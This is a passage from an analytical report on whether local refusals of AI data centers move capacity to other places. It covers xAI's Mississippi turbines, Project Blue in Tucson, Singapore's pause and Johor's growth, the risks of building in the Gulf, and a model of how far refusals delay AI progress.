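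Politics may not have been the only reason xAI went to Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based partly on satellite images, finds that the Memphis building has only a small domestic gas line, while the old power plant site still had its high-voltage lines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* seems right to say only that xAI went there "possibly to secure faster approval".

In January 2026, xAI announced a data center in Southaven, Mississippi, costing more than $20 billion. AP's *Elon Musk's xAI to build USD 20 billion data centre in Mississippi* (2026) described it as the company's third in the Memphis area. Colossus 2 was already running and kept growing, so the Southaven building added capacity rather than replacing a project Memphis had refused.

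### The turbine permits and the lawsuits

On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency let xAI run the Southaven turbines without an air permit, accepting that they were "mobile" and "temporary" because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. Seven were operating by September. Cleanview counted 59 in images from May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts (GW), more than the whole New Carlisle campus uses for computing.

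Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permanent plant, and in March 2026 the state issued an air permit for 41 turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced an appeal the next month. According to Our Tupelo, xAI had 69 temporary turbines by July, when the state agreed to let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late. The company says it will remove all 69 by July 2027.

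The NAACP sued xAI in federal court on April 14, 2026. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution, and the NAACP argues that this still applies when a turbine is on a trailer. In May, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

In June, the Trump administration's Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and claiming the power to end it. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused in October to dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress had meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. Less than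 two weeks later, she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She had not yet ruled on whether to shut them down, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

That ruling came 15 months after the state's letter. xAI expected to finish the permanent plant in early 2027, so the judge may not decide about the temporary turbines until xAI hardly needs them. The appeal against the permanent permit could still cause trouble for xAI.

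Fines probably won't stop xAI. The suit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. If the court counts one violation a day, that is about $3.7 million a month, while Anthropic alone has agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, because Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview profiled it.

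### How much time xAI lost

By August 22, 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (*xAI's Colossus 2*, 2025) had counted enough chillers on the site to cool about 200 megawatts (MW). They estimate that the equivalent work took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

Epoch's images show the Mississippi turbines in place but not fully connected on September 8. They appear to have been connected by October 19, when Epoch estimates that the first 239 MW of computing was running. So the cooling equipment may have been ready up to two months before it had electricity, though some of that time would have gone on installing chips anyway. By mid-June 2026, the campus had reached about 946 MW.

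Putting the power plant in Mississippi therefore delayed xAI by two months at most, and it may have saved time if a permit for dozens more turbines in Memphis would have taken longer. Opponents in Memphis got some of what they wanted, because xAI removed 20 turbines from the first site and built none at the second. But people near the Southaven plant now have the noise and exhaust instead. Scientific American describes a constant drone in nearby homes despite a $7 million sound wall.

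### On-site power as a way around the grid queue

A developer that wants grid power must wait while the utility studies the new load and builds any additional substations, lines or generation needed to serve it. Cleanview puts the wait at more than five years in places such as Virginia. With on-site power, the developer brings in gas, burns it in its own turbines and sends the electricity to the building over its own lines, often with batteries to help manage the supply. Colossus 1 opened four months after its first mobile generators arrived. Developers can also use on-site power until a grid connection is ready, and Colossus 1 now gets about 300 MW from the grid.

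Generating power on site with turbines is expensive, but the expense is small next to the cost of the chips. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, on top of $925 million in other turbine orders through 2029. The total is about 8 percent of the $35.8 billion that Epoch estimates Colossus 2 has cost, or less than two and a half months of Anthropic's payments. It excludes fuel, rented turbines and maintenance, so it can't be converted into a price per unit of electricity to compare with the grid's. But a company that earns over a billion dollars a month from a campus can pay much more for power if that lets the campus open a year earlier.

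The air permit then becomes the main approval to get, and it can add costs. In its suit, the NAACP asks the court to make xAI install the best available pollution controls as well as get a permit. If Judge Brown's reading of "mobile" stands, other developers in Mississippi can't expect to avoid the permit by leaving their turbines on trailers.

Equipment supply is the other limit. According to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA, waits for some large gas turbines exceed five years, about as long as the grid queue that developers are trying to avoid. xAI started early and rented turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues found that it accounted for 67 percent of the order book at Solaris, its main supplier. A developer that starts now may have trouble doing the same.

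Developers who can get turbines have more sites to choose from. A campus with its own power doesn't need a utility with spare capacity, and pauses on grid connections like the one in Texas don't stop it. It still needs land, gas and a regulator willing to issue the permit, but many more counties have those than have a spare gigawatt on the grid.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In Arizona, a developer kept its site and grid power after a city rejected its project. Beale Infrastructure planned Project Blue on 290 acres of Pima County land outside Tucson, with a first phase costing $3.6 billion. It wanted the city to annex the land and supply water, which officials said would be treated wastewater in the long term. In August 2025, the City Council voted unanimously against any involvement, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*.

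The council could withhold the city's water, but it didn't control the land or the electricity. On August 25, Beale and Tucson Electric Power filed an agreement with state regulators for 286 MW. On September 17, Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced a new design with closed-loop air cooling. The regulators approved the power agreement 4–1 in December, and the county completed the land sale on December 24. The state attorney general, the city and local organizers petitioned for a rehearing on the power agreement, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*.

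The county did get conditions in a renewed agreement, which required the air-cooled design and state-approved water rights. Beale also pledged to match all its electricity use with renewable energy. Matt Heinz, a county supervisor who supported the project, wanted such promises in writing before the sale, and Beale agreed "to the extent that state law allows it", according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

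Without city water, Beale drilled two wells. It expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, or 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, mostly for kitchens, bathrooms and similar uses, plus one to three million gallons to fill the cooling system. Its permits allow 96.5 acre-feet a year, more than four times the high end of that annual estimate. The original plan relied on recycled wastewater in the long run, but after the refusal the project switched to groundwater.

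The project's electricity supply stayed at 286 MW. ABC15 notes that air cooling often uses more energy than water cooling, so a little less of that power may reach the chips. By Epoch's usual ratios, the supply would support roughly 200 to 240 MW of computing, about as much as Colossus 2's first cluster. It is unknown whether frontier AI will run there. Local reporting linked the project to Amazon Web Services, but Real Estate Daily News quotes the company as saying it had no commitments to develop the project.

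The city's refusal caused more trouble once construction began in April 2026. The contractor had obtained a city water meter and was trucking water to the site to control dust. On May 4, the city manager objected and demanded that Beale give back two acre-feet of water credits. After the city revoked the meter, county inspectors cited the contractor for dust and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another water source. Cree (2026) reported in July, in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*, that a local recycling business had then supplied water until public backlash made it stop.

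None of this stopped the project. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reported in December that the wells were drilled and that Beale said it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028. Beale's backers had originally said the project could open by 2027, so the delay is one to two years, depending on what "by 2027" meant. The redesign took only about six weeks to announce, so the refusal probably explains just part of the delay.

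In October 2025, two months after Tucson's vote, a company Beale owns also applied to build on about 600 acres in the nearby town of Marana, whose council approved the rezoning unanimously. The land consists of two sites, and each would need 550 to 750 MW at full size, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*. Project Blue is still going ahead, so the Marana project is an expansion rather than a relocation, despite its timing. If Beale builds both, the region will have several times the capacity that Tucson objected to.

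Cooling changes don't satisfy every local government. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* reports that North Tonawanda, New York, extended a moratorium in June even though the project it blocked specified closed-loop cooling. The underlying complaint was noise. Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so its admission that better cooling often isn't enough is more believable.

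### Apex, North Carolina

The campus that Natelli Investments dropped in Wake County would have covered about 190 acres near the Shearon Harris nuclear plant. Its reported power demand was 250 or 300 MW. The land was outside Apex, so the developer needed the town to annex it, rezone it and change the town's zoning ordinance to allow data centers. More than 5,000 people signed a petition against the project.

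Natelli withdrew in March 2026, before the town of Apex had decided. Michael Natelli said the company was "no closer to getting a decision" and that Apex lacked the political appetite for the project, according to Bisnow's *Apex Data Center Scrapped*. In *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now* (Bae, 2026), Mayor Pro Tem Terry Mahaffey said the developer had "an aggressive timetable" that may not have fit the town's process. Both accounts suggest that delay was enough to make Natelli leave. Apex also adopted a one-year moratorium.

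Hoodline (2026) reported that neighboring Chatham County wasn't an easy alternative, because its own pause had begun the month before. Natelli said it might reconsider Apex if the town changes its rules.

It is unclear whether the capacity has reappeared elsewhere. Blackridge Research's *Apex NC Data Center Project* lists the campus as one of three that Natelli planned in North Carolina, so a new Natelli campus in the state wouldn't prove that the Apex capacity had moved, because it could be one of the other two. For now, the project counts as abandoned at that site.

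The Apex withdrawal was one of several in North Carolina. In 2025, developers also withdrew projects totaling 700 MW in Tarboro and Mooresville, and another in Matthews, according to WFDD's *Data center developers withdraw plans for Matthews project* (2025). The Apex, Tarboro and Mooresville projects total about 1 GW. Hoodline cites a projection that the state could still roughly double its data center capacity, to about 6 GW, over the next decade. Some of that growth may replace the lost projects, but it's impossible to tell how much from a statewide total.

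### How much refused capacity moves

AI Now Institute claims that refusals push developers into adjacent districts with weaker protections, but it gives no count and only one example, Memphis. The claim fits xAI's turbines fairly well, since Mississippi let the company run turbines for a year without permits. The data center doesn't support the claim, because it stayed in Memphis and no local authority had refused it.

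The Tucson and Apex cases also give the claim little support. Beale kept its original site and added one in Marana, which already had a data center ordinance barring the town's utility from supplying drinking water for cooling. Apex's neighbor had paused new projects before Natelli withdrew. Developers seem to look for land they can supply with power and a local government that wants the project. They may find both in a place with strict rules or in another part of the country. AI Now is probably right that refusals push some projects elsewhere, but those projects may not go to the adjacent district.

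Iceotope claims more broadly that the money "relocates", citing a Moody's projection that six large companies will spend $785 billion in 2026. The projection doesn't establish this, because the companies might have spent even more if nobody had refused them. Neither Iceotope nor AI Now estimates what share of the money relocated.

Any estimate of the share of blocked projects that relocated would depend heavily on how one counts. Data Center Watch's first report lists six blocked projects worth $17.8 billion in all. If Tract builds its second Phoenix project at the original $14 billion and none of the other five reappears, the relocated share would be 79 percent by value but only 17 percent by number of projects. For frontier AI, megawatts would be a better measure, and the computing capacity of the chips would be better still.

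A sound study would need four kinds of data:

- Every refused or withdrawn project above some size, with its planned capacity and opening date, including those that developers dropped quietly.
- The company that would have used the computers. Developers such as Beale and Natelli often build for someone else, and that company can lease space from a different developer after a refusal.
- That company's later sites in the United States and abroad, with their opening dates.
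- The company's plans before the refusal, to separate a true replacement from a campus it would have built anyway.

Satellite images and permits can supply much of the third item, as Epoch's work on Colossus 2 shows. The second and fourth are harder to find because companies keep tenants and site searches secret. State regulators could get some of this information by asking developers for it. Texas already requires developers to disclose their owners as a condition of connecting to the grid, and could also ask who will use the computers and which other sites the developer considered.

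## Whether refused capacity goes abroad

A developer refused one site may have considered others abroad, in Finland or Abu Dhabi for example. President Trump's threat to tax companies that build overseas assumes that many might do so. The evidence is mainly estimates of what a company would gain by leaving, plus one well-documented foreign case, Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022.

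### What a year's delay costs

The most detailed estimates come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It estimates what a hypothetical 100 MW data center full of Nvidia's GB200 chips would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

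For each country, they estimated the cost of construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and how long a site would take to open. They assumed that a site earns the same everywhere, starting at $10 an hour for each chip in use, with the chips busy 70 percent of the time and replaced every four years. They then added twelve years of income to the business's estimated value afterward, discounting future money by about 6 percent a year. The total, which they call life cycle value, is roughly $10 billion for a site in the United States. That figure averages one case in which the owner burns gas on site until a grid connection is ready and another in which the owner waits for the grid.

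The table gives their estimates of how much of that $10 billion various setbacks would destroy.

| Change at a 100 MW US data center | Loss in life cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
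| 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

By these figures, an owner should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. Losing a state's tax incentives costs the owner about as much as a six-month delay.

A year's delay would lose the owner only an estimated $543 million, even though the site would at first bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, because the owner would mostly receive the money later and would also pay for the chips later. At a discount rate of 6 percent a year, starting a $10 billion project a year late reduces its value today to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. That loss of about $570 million is close to the $543 million estimate, so the discount rate alone explains nearly all of the estimated cost.

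An AI company also falls behind its rivals while it waits, according to the paper, because it trains its next model later and wins fewer customers. The $543 million seems to leave this out, so a year's delay probably costs a frontier developer more, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

### How the countries rank

In the default case, the UAE ranks first and the United States second, with the UAE site worth about 3.5 percent more. Finland, Canada and India follow. The order depends mostly on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months from project approval to first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer and rise to first if they took nine months less.

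The paper reports moderate to high confidence in its American timeline, which draws on Epoch AI's records of about twenty large sites, and moderate to low confidence in the others. The 22-month estimate for the UAE depends largely on Epoch's forecast for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and the estimate for India's grid relies heavily on two sites from a single developer.

The hypothetical data center is also small. AI data centers first reached 100 MW in mid-2024, and the largest is now ten times that size. The paper argues that chips and most other costs grow in proportion to capacity, so the finances of a 1,000 MW campus should look similar. That is reasonable for costs but less so for waiting times. A utility with 100 MW to spare may need years to supply 1,000 MW, so the ranking could be quite different at frontier scale.

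The ranking compares projects that nobody has refused, which is its biggest limitation for a study of refusals. Its timelines start once a project has its permits, so they leave out early land permitting and planning, when a county board would vote no. They are also based on a fairly welcoming place within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

### Why the ranking doesn't show anyone leaving

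The fall to fifth place happens only if the typical American project loses a year. One county's refusal doesn't cause that, and New York's pause doesn't change the estimate for Texas. A developer that loses three months finding another American site gives up $178 million on a 100 MW project, or less than 2 percent of its value. The audit of local pauses found only three projects nationwide that the pauses were likely to delay.

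The model also poorly predicts where companies have built so far. On its default figures, a company would gain about $350 million per 100 MW by choosing the UAE, even without an American refusal. Yet in May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States. Finland ranks close behind the United States in the model, but according to the same report, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, Indiana. Either the differences between the leading countries are too small for the model to measure reliably, or companies care about things it leaves out, such as access to chips, physical security and being near their own engineers. In either case, a developer could stay in the United States despite a real delay there.

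A refusal that applied wherever developers want to build would give them more reason to go abroad, and its most likely target is on-site gas power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's. That slightly overstates their own estimates, which are 30 months for an American site that waits for the grid and 18 for one that burns its own gas. Losing the gas option would therefore add six months to their 24-month average and still leave the United States a year ahead of Germany, unless the extra applicants made the grid queue much longer. But a six-month delay costs $353 million, as much as the UAE's whole lead is worth. If several large states stopped issuing air permits for turbines, as Texas briefly did, the financial case for leaving would be much stronger than any county moratorium has made it.

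### Whether the UAE is cheaper

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared only the cost of building and running a 100 MW data center in the UAE and the United States, and found similar totals. The United States had cheaper energy, a better climate for cooling and an experienced industry, but its main disadvantages were expensive construction and permitting delays. The estimates are provisional because nobody had built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE when GovAI made the comparison. They also leave out any difference between the two countries in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection.

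The claim that electricity is cheaper in the UAE is open to dispute. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025) puts the price at 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in the UAE and 10.9 cents in Texas. But the Carnegie analysis assumes that an American data center pays about 7.5 cents in all, which would eliminate the difference. Even a 50 percent rise in the American price would cost the owner less than a six-month delay, so a company is unlikely to move abroad for cheaper electricity.

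If costs are about equal, American companies must have another reason for wanting to build in the UAE. GovAI suggests subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, business that the investment might bring, or a wish to hedge against delays in the United States. A company hedging against delays would build in both countries and rely more on the foreign site if the American one ran late. Refusals could then shift capacity abroad even if no company canceled an American campus and announced a foreign replacement.

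### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is the usual example of a pause that sent data centers across a border. In the five years before the pause, the government approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of computing capacity on industrial state land, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the government stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped their development on existing state land because of this growth and their heavy use of electricity and water. It told the industry in 2019.

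Singapore's pause slowed data center growth but did not stop it. Data centers that already had approval kept opening, and JLL, a property consultancy, lists several that did in 2021 and 2022, including Google's third. The pause ended in 2022 with a competition in which four operators won capacity by promising efficient designs. Singapore had about 1,000 MW in 2021 and more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026).

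Meanwhile, Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometer causeway from Singapore, grew from almost nothing into one of Asia's main data center hubs. Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green?*, a law firm's article, reports that Johor's live capacity was 10 MW four years earlier. In the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 MW running, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) puts investment in Johor since Singapore's moratorium at $35 billion.

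Some of the more dramatic figures combine operating data centers with planned ones. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) reported that supply had grown a hundredfold in five years, to nearly 1,600 MW, but most of that was still under construction or waiting for land, power or approvals. Operating capacity alone did not pass 1,000 MW until 2026.

The pause clearly helped Johor. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) says the pause "prompted a rapid migration" to Johor and to Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. Another account of the same market research, Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report*, gives further reasons for the boom, including cheaper electricity and labor, local regulations, and proximity to Singapore. Land in Johor is also cheaper and far more plentiful. The pause ended in the year ChatGPT came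 out, after which demand for computing rose almost everywhere.

These causes are hard to separate. By a rough calculation, Singapore's pause might explain well under half of Johor's boom or nearly all of it, depending on how much capacity Singapore would otherwise have approved. At its old rate of 768 MW in five years, Singapore would have approved about 460 MW during a three-year pause. If Johor took all of that, it would account for less than half of the capacity the state now has running. But Singapore's approvals had been growing two and a half times from one five-year period to the next. At that pace, Singapore would have approved about 1,150 MW in three years, which is roughly Johor's entire running capacity.

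Singapore is also more like an American county than like the United States, because it is small, has little spare land, and a developer could serve the same customers from just over the border in Johor. For a developer refused in New York, the equivalent of Johor is probably Pennsylvania or Ohio. Singapore's experience suggests that refused capacity goes to the nearest place with available power and land, which for most American refusals is still in the United States.

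Demand is still moving from Singapore to Johor four years after the pause ended. BusinessToday reports that Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW of new capacity in 2026, far less than developers had asked for, and that the ratings agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. A yearly limit on new capacity can therefore send as much of it abroad as a brief pause.

### Pauses in the places that might take refused projects

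Johor has since begun to refuse projects itself. In November 2025 it stopped approving the two most basic types of data center, which can use up to 50 million liters of water a day, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. People living beside one construction site complained of dust and breathing problems, and Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes protests over a data center complex in the state as the first of their kind in Malaysia.

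Malaysia's national government also screens data centers, and it favors those for AI, which are the ones that people worried about AI would most like to stop. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that the country had been turning away data centers unrelated to AI for almost two years, while applications that bring advanced technology and AI are "easily approved", according to WaterTech Online's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits*.

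Opposition to construction could in theory also push projects out of Malaysia. After Johor put off new data centers until 2027 for lack of water, a member of parliament asked how much investment had been postponed or might go to rival countries. The investment ministry answered that there was none as of January (Malay Mail, *Malaysia sees no data centre delays despite Johor’s water‑supply pause, says Miti*, 2026). The ministry's job is to attract investment, so this isn't an independent count, and developers may take longer than a few months to give up.

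Parts of Europe restricted data centers earlier. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s, and in December 2025 the country's energy regulator began allowing new sites again if they provide enough generation to cover their own demand. The Netherlands paused permits for the largest data centers for nine months in 2022. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, mention in passing that Thailand and Hamilton, Ontario, have temporarily halted data center construction. The claim about Thailand needs better support, because an analyst quoted by The Business Times described the market near Bangkok as growing faster than Johor's, though from a smaller base.

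Waiting for a grid connection can delay a data center even where no government has declared a pause. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, drawing largely on International Energy Agency figures, report waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The wait in the United States is one to three years, though it reaches seven in Northern Virginia. A developer that left the United States to escape a one-year moratorium could easily wait longer in Europe.

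### Chips and electricity

The federal government can block an AI data center in Abu Dhabi by denying export licenses for its chips, though it has little say over one in Ohio. American companies design almost all advanced AI chips and need a license to export them to many countries.

Washington has already used this power to keep capacity in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed building data centers with the UAE but turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected, according to a late-2024 article by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The article also said that in September 2024 Microsoft was still waiting for licenses to ship some of the equipment for its project with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

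The Trump administration has been more willing to allow chip exports. It rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May 2025 it reached a deal with the UAE that includes 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Late in 2025 it approved exports to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises*.

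The quota is large enough to matter for frontier AI. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is to hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Informa Connect, an events company. At that ratio, 500,000 chips would fill about 1,000 MW of data centers a year, and American companies would have 800 MW of it. Their share is small compared with the 38 GW of computing capacity forecast for the United States in 2027, but it would add most of New Carlisle's capacity every year, enough for a single developer to train a leading model. However, a company that moved abroad to escape a county board would depend on licenses from the Commerce Department, which this administration or the next could stop issuing.

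The Gulf also has much less electricity than the United States, which generated more than five times as much in 2023 as all six Gulf monarchies combined. The UAE's advantage is that officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. The campus planned there would eventually need 5 GW, more than London uses on average. A government can find that much power for one favored site more easily than for ten, so the UAE could take some refused American projects but probably not a large share of the industry.

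### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf during Iran's war with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged the buildings, cut off their power, and led to water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said that the site in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) dates the damage to March 7, but news outlets had reported it by March 4, so the earlier date looks right.

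In April, Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in the UAE, which the UAE denied. In a video released days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard showed Stargate UAE from above at night and threatened to attack technology sites if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that if the war is short and construction is six months late and somewhat more expensive, a UAE site would be worth about 1.7 percent less than an American one. If the war is long and the delay is one year, it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would rank sixth.

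These scenarios may underestimate the cost of building in the UAE. They assume that war insurance costs 0.5 or 1 percent of invested capital each year. But the paper also cites an estimate that the price rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5 percent. Prices may have fallen since then, and an owner might insure only part of a campus. Still, full coverage is hard to buy at any price because chips make up most of a data center's cost and a cheap drone can destroy them.

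The war hasn't ended the Gulf's AI ambitions. In April, a paper from the Baker Institute (2026), a policy center at Rice University, still expected the region to remain prominent in AI. But to a company choosing where to build, a hostile zoning board in Michigan now looks much less worrying than a missile strike in Abu Dhabi.

### What can safely sit abroad

Brookings argues that the sensible question is which equipment and which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It began a nine-month research project on this in August 2026, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, so most of its answers are still to come. Its opening paper would have governments and companies ask several things about a proposed foreign site:

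- What will the computers do? Some of the work of answering users' questions has to happen abroad, near the users, but a training site holds unreleased models and research that a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal.
- What can the host government demand? It may have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates, and even close allies have laws that don't match American interests.
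- Who owns and runs the site? An American cloud company's own campus carries different risks from one that a foreign firm operates for it.
- Which weaknesses can anyone fix? Better construction or a contract may deal with some of them. No agreement with the host can guarantee a building's safety from a third country's drones.

Training is the work that developers could most easily move abroad, since distance hinders it least, but it is also the work that the federal government has most reason to keep in the United States. Training models at home and only running them abroad lowers the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. To run a model, a data center needs a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them has the model.

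Experts who spoke to Transformer thought theft would be much easier abroad, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate there. They also worried that a host country could smuggle the chips to China or rent them to Chinese companies over the internet. The security conditions on the G42 and Humain licenses are meant to prevent this. How well they work depends on inspection, which is harder abroad.

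To address the legal worry, Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", where a foreign company's data would stay subject to its home country's law. According to CSIS, this would let companies avoid tedious regulation. The arrangement might reassure a company's lawyers, but the host would still control the electricity and the roads. Brookings warns that a country hosting a large share of American computing would gain leverage over the United States in a dispute, and that moving the equipment back would be slow and expensive.

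### The reasons companies give

Writers often say that American obstacles are driving data centers overseas. CSIS says permitting limits and grid bottlenecks increase the pressure to locate computing abroad. Transformer made the same argument in 2024 and cited a site that Meta reportedly gave up after someone found a rare bee species nearby, but it didn't connect that decision to any project in another country. These accounts also concern power shortages and slow regulation in general, problems that existed before towns began refusing data centers in large numbers.

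No developer appears to have publicly named a refusal by an American town, county or state as its reason for building abroad. OpenAI's stated reason for Stargate UAE was that the site could serve about half the world's population within a 2,000-mile radius, according to Informa Connect. Local opposition is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI announced the project in mid-2025 and most of the local bans and pauses in the United States came in 2026.

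The companies' silence is only weak evidence. A developer negotiating with a county could gain by threatening to take its campus overseas, so if the threat were believable, one might expect to hear it more often. But since November, any company that admits to leaving because of a refusal has risked attention from a president who wants to tax companies for leaving. It is easier to say that it is expanding to serve new customers, which may well also be true.

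## Whether delaying facilities lowers the risk from AI

If a county refuses a campus and nobody builds a replacement anywhere, the world has less computing capacity than it otherwise would. For people who worry about advanced AI, this helps only if the shortage delays the most capable models and somebody uses the added time to make those models less dangerous, through safety research or binding rules for companies.

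### How far a refusal sets back capacity

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity normally grows by a factor *g* each year, so a stock of 1 becomes *g*, and *g* − 1 of that is new. Officials refuse a share *b* of the new capacity, and companies build a share *r* of the refused part somewhere else within the year. The net loss is *s* = *b*(1 − *r*) of the year's additions, and the stock reaches only 1 + (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1). The lag is the time that normal growth would need to close the gap:

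lag in years = ln[*g* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1))] / ln *g*

If *g* is 2.5, *b* is 20 percent, and developers rebuild three-quarters of the refused capacity elsewhere, then *s* is 5 percent and the stock ends the year at 2.425 instead of 2.5, a lag of about 12 days. If they rebuild none of it, the stock reaches 2.2 and the lag is 51 days. A complete halt with no relocation leaves the stock at 1, a lag of one year.

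These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *b* or *r*. The growth rate is better known. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing steadily, installed capacity eventually grows at the same rate. The newest figure for installed capacity, from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is 2.6-fold growth in a year. Installed capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table gives the lag in days for all three rates.

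| Net loss of a year's new capacity | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 2.6 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a fifth refused, three-quarters of it rebuilt) | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 10% (a fifth refused, half of it rebuilt) | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| 20% (a fifth refused, none rebuilt) | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| 75% (roughly, a national American halt with nothing moving abroad) | 238 | 236 | 230 |
| 100% (a worldwide halt) | 365 | 365 | 365 |

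The growth rate has little effect. The main factor is how much capacity is permanently lost, which depends heavily on the share that relocates. The 75 percent row assumes that new capacity is divided among countries in the same proportions as existing capacity in May 2025, when the United States had almost three-quarters of it.

The pauses in force in September 2026 were well below 20 percent. SemiAnalysis expected them to delay 2.3 GW, about a tenth of the 22 GW then under construction for 2027. If none of that 2.3 GW were ever completed, the lag would be about 25 days. Rejected rezonings and withdrawn projects would add to the lag, but much of the 2.3 GW will probably still open eventually.

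The formula understates the effect of refusals in one way and overstates it in another. If officials refused the same share every year, the annual lags of 51 days would add up to more than eight months after five years. But an American site takes around two years to go from approval to its first running chips, so a refusal today mostly reduces capacity in late 2028. If the most dangerous models arrive before then, that refusal will probably do little about them.

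### Whether less capacity means later models

Critics of a moratorium say that even a year's freeze on construction would delay AI capabilities by only a few months, because companies would keep improving their methods on the chips they have.

If training compute stood still for a year while algorithms improved at their usual rate, AI progress would be delayed by roughly seven months. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms add the equivalent of another 3.5-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, compute accounts for 56 percent of the combined growth, so a year without compute growth would bring 44 percent of normal progress. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval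 from about twofold to 37-fold a year, which corresponds to delays from more than eight months to under four.

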